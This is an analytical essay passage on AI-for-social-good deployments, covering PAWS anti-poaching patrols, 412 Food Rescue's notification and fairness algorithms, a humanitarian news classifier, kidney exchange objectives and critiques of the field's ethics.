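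The survey's main explanation was funding. Universities led most of the projects and usually paid for them with research grants, which are unsuitable for keeping a service running. Even a pilot can strain a grant's budget. Companies have more money and infrastructure, and the survey called for new kinds of partnership to give academics access to both.

Some partners care more about having an "AI story" to tell than about the problem the tool addresses. Shi and colleagues asked whether such a story might still help society more than better data processing would, if it won a grant that paid for five more social workers. They also warned that published lessons about deployment are unreliable, because researchers tend to report only the obstacles they overcame.

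They thought a project could succeed if people kept using its tool, or if it changed how people dealt with the problem even after the tool was gone. This is fair, since a charity might learn from a model which trips go unclaimed and then permanently change its schedule. But this standard could also excuse almost any abandoned tool, so researchers who claim this kind of success should be able to show what changed in practice.

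### What happened to the plan for 600 parks?

In 2020, the survey's most ambitious example of lasting use was PAWS. It would be able to reach over 600 conservation sites through a collaboration with Microsoft and SMART, software that parks use to record patrols.

Later that year, Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020) reported that risk maps would be available to any park that downloaded the next version of SMART. The feature that recommends patrols was not ready. Rangers in Cambodia followed clues such as trampled grass and rarely kept to a single path, so prescribing an exact route was unrealistic.

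That next version, SMART 7, came with only a beta version of PAWS for testing, according to SMART's account of a field visit to Belize. The main problems there were illegal logging and hunting with guns, whereas earlier field tests had mostly dealt with snares. Lily Xu, who helped lead the PAWS work at Harvard, named eleven parks in connection with it on a conference poster (Xu, 2022). She also noted there that large-scale deployment "requires quality engineering". She has been SMART's AI lead since 2022, according to her CV (Columbia Engineering, 2025).

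*Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes plans to pilot a new prediction model in Uganda and Nigeria and to add it to SMART only if the results are good. Mongabay's *Flagship conservation platforms SMART and EarthRanger join forces in new tech partnership* (2026) reported that SMART had reached 1,200 sites by March 2026, but that its owners are merging it with a rival, EarthRanger, and will eventually phase it out. The article doesn't mention PAWS.

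The plan made a test version available to hundreds of parks, but there is no good evidence that hundreds use it. A park can install SMART without anyone looking at its predictions. Rony García of the Wildlife Conservation Society in Guatemala told Mongabay that everyone had collected a lot of data but "very few people are really analyzing" it. The merger also shows a risk in Fang's advice to build tools into a partner's existing software, because someone has to rebuild the connection when that software changes.

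### Which systems are still in use?

Several of Fang's other projects, including NewsPanda and NewsSerow, have lasted longer than a typical research grant. Both find online news relevant to conservation for the World Wide Fund for Nature (WWF). Shi, who worked on both with Fang, listed them as deployed in his CV (Shi, 2025).

| System | Partner | In use since | Latest evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
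| Ferry patrols | US Coast Guard | 2013 | Fang, April 2024 |
| Notification timing | 412 Food Rescue | February 2020 | Shi, January 2025 |
| Volunteer recommender | 412 Food Rescue | 2022 trial, later full integration | Shi, 2025 |
| NewsPanda | WWF in the UK, India and Nepal | February 2022 | Shi, January 2025 |
| NewsSerow | WWF in Nepal and Colombia | 2023 | Shi, January 2025 |
| RescueLens | 412 Food Rescue | May 2025 | Raman and colleagues, November 2025 |

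Nearly all of this evidence comes from the developers, and none of it is later than 2025. The food rescue app was still running in August 2026, when Food Rescue Hero's *One million food rescues* (2026) announced that some 63,000 volunteers had used it. The recommender is therefore probably still running too.

### A comparison from humanitarian work

Abilov, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had similar experiences with a very different partner, Insecurity Insight, an organisation that tracks violence affecting aid work. *Operationalizing AI for Good* describes how the company Dataminr built a model for the organisation that finds relevant news articles in English, French and Arabic for experts to review.

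Before the launch, the team ran the model alongside the old system for two weeks. At the setting the partner had first asked for, the model would have sent the experts about 951 English articles a week, compared with 46 before. The partner chose a stricter setting that would send about 367, although it found only 40% of the relevant articles in the test. The choice depended on how much the staff could read, which an offline accuracy score does not measure.

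Four months after the launch, experts were confirming 3.6 times as many relevant articles for 3.2 times as much work. This is a before-and-after comparison, and much of the gain came from adding a huge new source of news. But for English articles on food security, the F1 score fell from 0.679 offline to 0.014 in use. The team traced this to inconsistent labelling by the experts, who had been given unclear guidance, so the low score may reflect the labels as much as the model.

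As with the food rescue recommender, the model's performance later dropped, and the team gave the partner tools to monitor and retrain it. Fang's group moved its model to a commercial cloud service, while Abilov and colleagues ran a small model on the partner's existing server to avoid new costs. A cloud service makes updates easier, but a small organisation has to keep paying for it after the researchers leave.

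### Are field trials too slow and costly for small partners?

Months of testing may be more than a charity with few staff can manage. Shi and colleagues acknowledged that randomised trials are often infeasible and pilots hard to fund. In those cases, they said, researchers should run a simpler field trial instead of relying on stored data. They also suggested that researchers without much experience start with small, local problems.

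Simpler trials catch serious faults. A two-week trial showed that Insecurity Insight's staff would be overwhelmed, and a few patrols exposed the worst problems with PAWS. Such trials are much worse at measuring benefits, as the 2020 food rescue figures show.

Randomisation is also not always difficult. 412 Food Rescue sends notifications for many trips every week, so once the software was in place, each trip could be randomly assigned a scheme, and two months produced a usable answer. Getting to that point was harder, and the trial, the first of its kind on the platform, came more than two years after the charity adopted the new notification timing. Anti-poaching patrols are fewer and slower, and each one takes rangers' time. A small partner with few decisions to randomise will usually have to accept weaker evidence, and researchers should then claim less for the tool.

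## Fairness, ethical decisions and unintended effects

A field trial can show that a tool achieves its goal without showing that the goal was right. In the podcast from about the end of 2018, Fang told Laskowski that AI researchers "may not even have the expertise to judge what is ethical". Her example was using AI to allocate social housing more efficiently, which inevitably raises questions of fairness and privacy. This is why she invited other professors into her course on AI for social good.

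### Who should set the goal?

Fang's main example was the work on kidney exchanges by Tuomas Sandholm, a colleague at Carnegie Mellon. Some patients have a relative who is willing to give them a kidney but isn't compatible, and an exchange looks for pairs that can swap donors. In Laskowski's summary, the aim might be to maximise the number of transplants, overall compatibility or the number of lives saved.

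These aims can lead to different matches. In a hypothetical case, an exchange can carry out only one of three plans because the plans share some donors. Each transplant has a compatibility score out of 10, and "lives saved" counts patients who would otherwise die before another match was found.

| Plan | Transplants | Total compatibility | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 15 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 18 | 1 |
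| C | 2 | 12 | 2 |

Each plan is the best by one measure, so a person has to choose the measure before an algorithm can find the best plan. Fang concluded that "there needs to be a discussion with all kinds of experts" about the goal.

Doctors can estimate how long each kidney would last and how urgently each patient needs one. But medical knowledge alone doesn't settle whether a third transplant is worth more than two better matches, because that is a question of values. Patients have a claim to be heard too. Fang mentioned only experts in the podcast, but in her 2024 slides she told students to include the affected community.

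Leaving the goal to a partner organisation has its own problems. *Becoming Good at AI for Good* (2021) describes a technical team that works with partners to define good outcomes because its expertise is only technical. This is close to Fang's position. In kidney exchange, however, the natural partners are the transplant centres that hold back some of their patients. Shi and colleagues wrote in their 2020 survey that the centres hold patients back for profit and simpler logistics, and that most of the cases they send to the exchange are hard to match.

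Suppose patient-donor pairs A and B at one hospital can swap with each other. On a national exchange, A could instead swap with pair C and B with pair D, so four patients would get kidneys instead of two. The hospital's own two patients get kidneys either way, so it has little reason to list A and B there. If it doesn't, even a perfect matching algorithm cannot help C and D.

### Questions for organisations buying AI

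Laskowski's podcast was for chief information officers, who often buy AI tools built by others. Fang said that all these algorithms probably rely on some assumptions, so buyers should ask when those assumptions would fail and what would happen then.

*Global Rewards in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Raman, Shi and Fang, 2024) proposes a way to choose which food rescue volunteers to notify. It assumes that charities are indifferent to the trade-off between completing trips and keeping volunteers engaged, because volunteers who lose interest are less likely to accept trips later. That assumption is reasonable over a year, but a charity with hot meals to deliver tonight might care much more about tonight's trip. An algorithm built on this assumption could hold back notifications that the charity would want to send.

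Fang warned that buyers might struggle to get answers from the developers and suggested that "a third party or something" might investigate. She added that this was her personal opinion, and she did not say who would pay the investigator or provide access to the data. The advice is still sensible because developers have an interest in presenting their tools well. Her own projects could use more independent investigation, since nearly all the published evidence on the food rescue tools comes from people who helped build them.

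### Effects beyond the target problem

Fang advises measuring the impact on everyone affected, through surveys, interviews or quantitative data. In food rescue, those affected include volunteers, dispatchers, donors, the organisations that receive food and the people who eat it.

The 2022 trial mainly measured whether volunteers claimed trips, which matters to everyone involved but does not show who received more food. RescueLens had analysed over 600 volunteer comments by November 2025, according to Raman and colleagues, but it does not collect comments from the people who receive the food.

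Some effects fall outside the problem the AI is meant to solve. Shi and colleagues suggested that poachers might turn to other crimes, but did not measure whether they do. The PAWS field trials couldn't have detected such a shift, because they counted signs of poaching in the places rangers patrolled. To find out, researchers would have to track household incomes and other offences in nearby villages, and compare them with villages near similar parks without the new patrols. An increase in illegal logging, for example, would reduce the patrols' net benefit without proving them a mistake, and might strengthen the case for offering villagers another source of income.

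### How notifications can favour some districts

In their 2022 paper on food rescue notifications, Shi and colleagues named "unforeseen consequences of the intervention" as one of the obstacles to such work. One possible consequence is that some districts get much better service than others. Pittsburgh's downtown region has about 720 volunteers nearby, who live an average of 7.7 km from their pick-ups. The worst-served region, in the northwest, has about 85, who live an average of 10.6 km away.

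An algorithm that notifies the volunteers most likely to help tends to work best in areas with many volunteers. In a hypothetical example, a charity can send ten notifications, each with a 20% chance of getting a trip completed in a dense district and a 5% chance in a sparse one. Sending all ten to the dense district gives 2 expected trips. An even split gives 1.25 but serves both districts.

Tang, Raman and colleagues, including Fang, argued in *Contextual Budget Bandit for Food Rescue Volunteer Engagement* (2025) that this has been a real problem. They cited a 2021 paper by Shi, Fang and a co-author from 412 Food Rescue, in which the recommender had a completion rate of almost 90% in areas such as downtown but only 40% in some outer suburbs.

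In the later randomised trial, however, the recommender's gains came in the outer suburbs and not downtown. The 2021 figures came out before that trial, so they probably describe a test on past records. Both results could be true, since a suburb can improve a lot and still be far behind. But the trial is better evidence of what the recommender changed, and it suggests that the recommender narrowed the gap between districts.

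### The Contextual Budget Bandit

Tang and colleagues' remedy is to give each region its own quota of notifications. They model the problem as a restless multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines whose odds change even when nobody plays them. Each machine represents a volunteer, who can be active or inactive. Some simulated volunteers readily claim trips in certain regions, then become inactive and are very hard to win back. The algorithm must therefore account for how a notification today will affect the volunteer's later behaviour.

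The quotas must satisfy

Σ *f*<sub>k</sub> · *B*<sub>k</sub> ≤ *B*

where *f*<sub>k</sub> is the share of trips that arise in region *k*, *B*<sub>k</sub> is the number of notifications for each trip there, and *B* is the average number the charity can send per trip. If half the trips come from each of two regions and *B* is 5, quotas of 4 and 6 are allowed.

Flexible quotas alone do not make the system fair. An algorithm that only wants the highest total will save notifications in difficult regions and spend them in easy ones. Tang and colleagues therefore added a fairness index:

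fairness = min<sub>k</sub> (*R*<sub>k</sub> / *R*)

Here *R*<sub>k</sub> is the average reward per trip in region *k*, and *R* is the average over all trips. An index of 1 means that every region has the same average reward, and 0 means that at least one region has an average reward of zero. The charity can set a minimum index, and the algorithm looks for the highest total reward that can be achieved while meeting it.

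The next table applies the index to the invented example, supposing that trips arise equally often in the two districts.

| Notifications (dense / sparse) | Expected trips (dense + sparse) | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 |
| 5 / 5 | 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 | 0.4 |
| 4 / 6 | 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 | 0.55 |
| 2 / 8 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | 1 |

Sending equal numbers of notifications still leaves results far from equal. Complete equality reduces the number of trips from 2 to 0.8, which few charities would accept, so choosing a minimum is an ethical decision for people rather than the algorithm.

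Tang and colleagues tested the method in simulations that used the locations and other features of real volunteers and regions. A typical run had 50 volunteers, three regions and an average of five notifications per trip. Without a fairness requirement, downtown got most of the volunteers' support. With a fairness minimum of 0.5, much more of it went to the suburbs, especially the northwest. The researchers found a trade-off between fairness and total reward and plotted it as a curve, but they did not say how many trips would be lost at a given level of fairness.

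They reported no field test. Size may also be an obstacle, because with 1,000 volunteers their best algorithm had not finished after 12 hours. A simpler one took under a minute but did worse when the fairness requirement was strict.

The model may also overestimate how much fairness reduces efficiency, because it adds up a reward for each volunteer notified, while in practice a second willing volunteer for the same trip adds nothing. Suppose the ten notifications in the example concern only two trips, one in each district. Sending all ten for the dense district's trip gives it an 89% chance of finding a volunteer, or 0.89 expected trips. An even split gives the two trips chances of 67% and 23%, or 0.90 expected trips, so the fairer plan also fills very slightly more trips on average.

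Other non-profits have also improved fairness without an obvious loss. Levitt (2026) reported in *Using Data Science to Get Food and Volunteers Where They're Needed Most* that a redesigned system at Feeding America sent more donations to smaller food banks and reduced waste. Changes to VolunteerMatch's website left fewer volunteer opportunities unfilled while keeping sign-ups steady.

### Who gets the food?

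The regions in Tang and colleagues' model seem to be where donors offer food. Completing more trips from a suburb is fairer to its donors, but the food may go to people somewhere else.

*Efficiency and Fairness of Food Rescue Platforms* (Yuan, Lo and colleagues, 2019), an earlier workshop paper that Fang co-wrote, studied 412 Food Rescue's records from January to August 2018. A small share of the recipient organisations got most of the donations. The most favoured received 420 donations and others received none.

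The team proposed an algorithm that keeps a running total for each recipient and offers the next donation to whichever is furthest below a cap. When every recipient has reached the cap, the totals reset to zero. With a very low cap, recipients take turns. In a test on past donations, this gave each recipient between 25 and 33 donations, but the organisation that received the least food got only 841 pounds. A high cap raised that minimum to 1,469 pounds, but at least one recipient got only six donations.

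So a charity that wants to be fair must still choose between equal numbers of donations and equal amounts of food. Neither accounts for how many people each organisation feeds, so equal amounts would favour a small pantry over a large one. Yuan and colleagues admitted that their definition of fairness was not the only criterion and planned to work with the dispatchers on others. The 2020 survey mentions another approach by Lee and colleagues, which models people's preferences and uses the predictions as votes on where a donation should go.

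The company behind the charity's app now offers its own tool. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution* explains that the tool removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then ranks the rest, moving up those that are near the donor or haven't had a recent delivery. Food Rescue Hero's *People over algorithms* reports that deliveries to the quarter of sites that received the fewest doubled after a new feature, apparently this tool, launched. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because sites at the bottom in one period often recover by chance in the next, and the platform may have grown.

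### What the survey left out

In their 2020 survey, Shi and colleagues left out research on the fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics of AI solutions and referred readers to other surveys. They called these issues "second-order problems", but also "critical to the successful delivery" of AI for social good. They did include inequality when it was the social problem a project set out to solve.

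The survey by Shi and colleagues, which covers more than a thousand papers, discusses privacy and biased data but classes explainability as a secondary problem. Its own case studies show how hard it is to separate secondary problems from central ones. In Flint, a model accurately predicted which homes had lead pipes in 2016 and 2017, but in 2018 the city switched to a cruder method that performed badly. One reason the survey gives for this setback is that residents had asked, "you did my neighbor's pipe but didn't do mine, why is that?" Shi and colleagues suggested that a more explainable algorithm could have helped. The city brought the model back in 2019.

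Critics have also questioned AI for social good as a whole. *Envisioning Communities* (2021) argues that the field of AI has yet to develop a moral compass, and that this is generally true of AI for social good too. It cites Moore's argument that the word "good" can distract from harm and that "not bad" would be a better label. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) adds that, without a thorough definition of social good, the label covers projects with opposing politics, such as making the police more accountable and making police operations more effective.

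The survey's scope does not mean that Fang ignores ethics, fairness or transparency. She said publicly in 2018 that researchers should not settle ethical questions alone, and her group published on fairness in food rescue before the survey appeared and returned to the subject in 2025. On transparency, the 2024 paper by Shi and colleagues on difficult trips drew on interviews with the people involved and offered volunteers explanations of its predictions. However, her group has tested its fairness algorithms only on stored or simulated data, whereas it has tested its efficiency tools in the field.

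Fang has less of an answer to the point about politics. The survey covers both kinds of police project, including a system that flags officers at risk of misconduct and another that detects suspected pickpockets from travel records. On public surveillance, Shi and colleagues wrote that they shared many of the concerns but would "focus on its use in good hands", which assumes an answer to the critics' question. Fang's advice to discuss goals with many kinds of experts would help only if the team did this before choosing a partner, because a team that has agreed to build a tool for the police has already chosen whose goals to serve.
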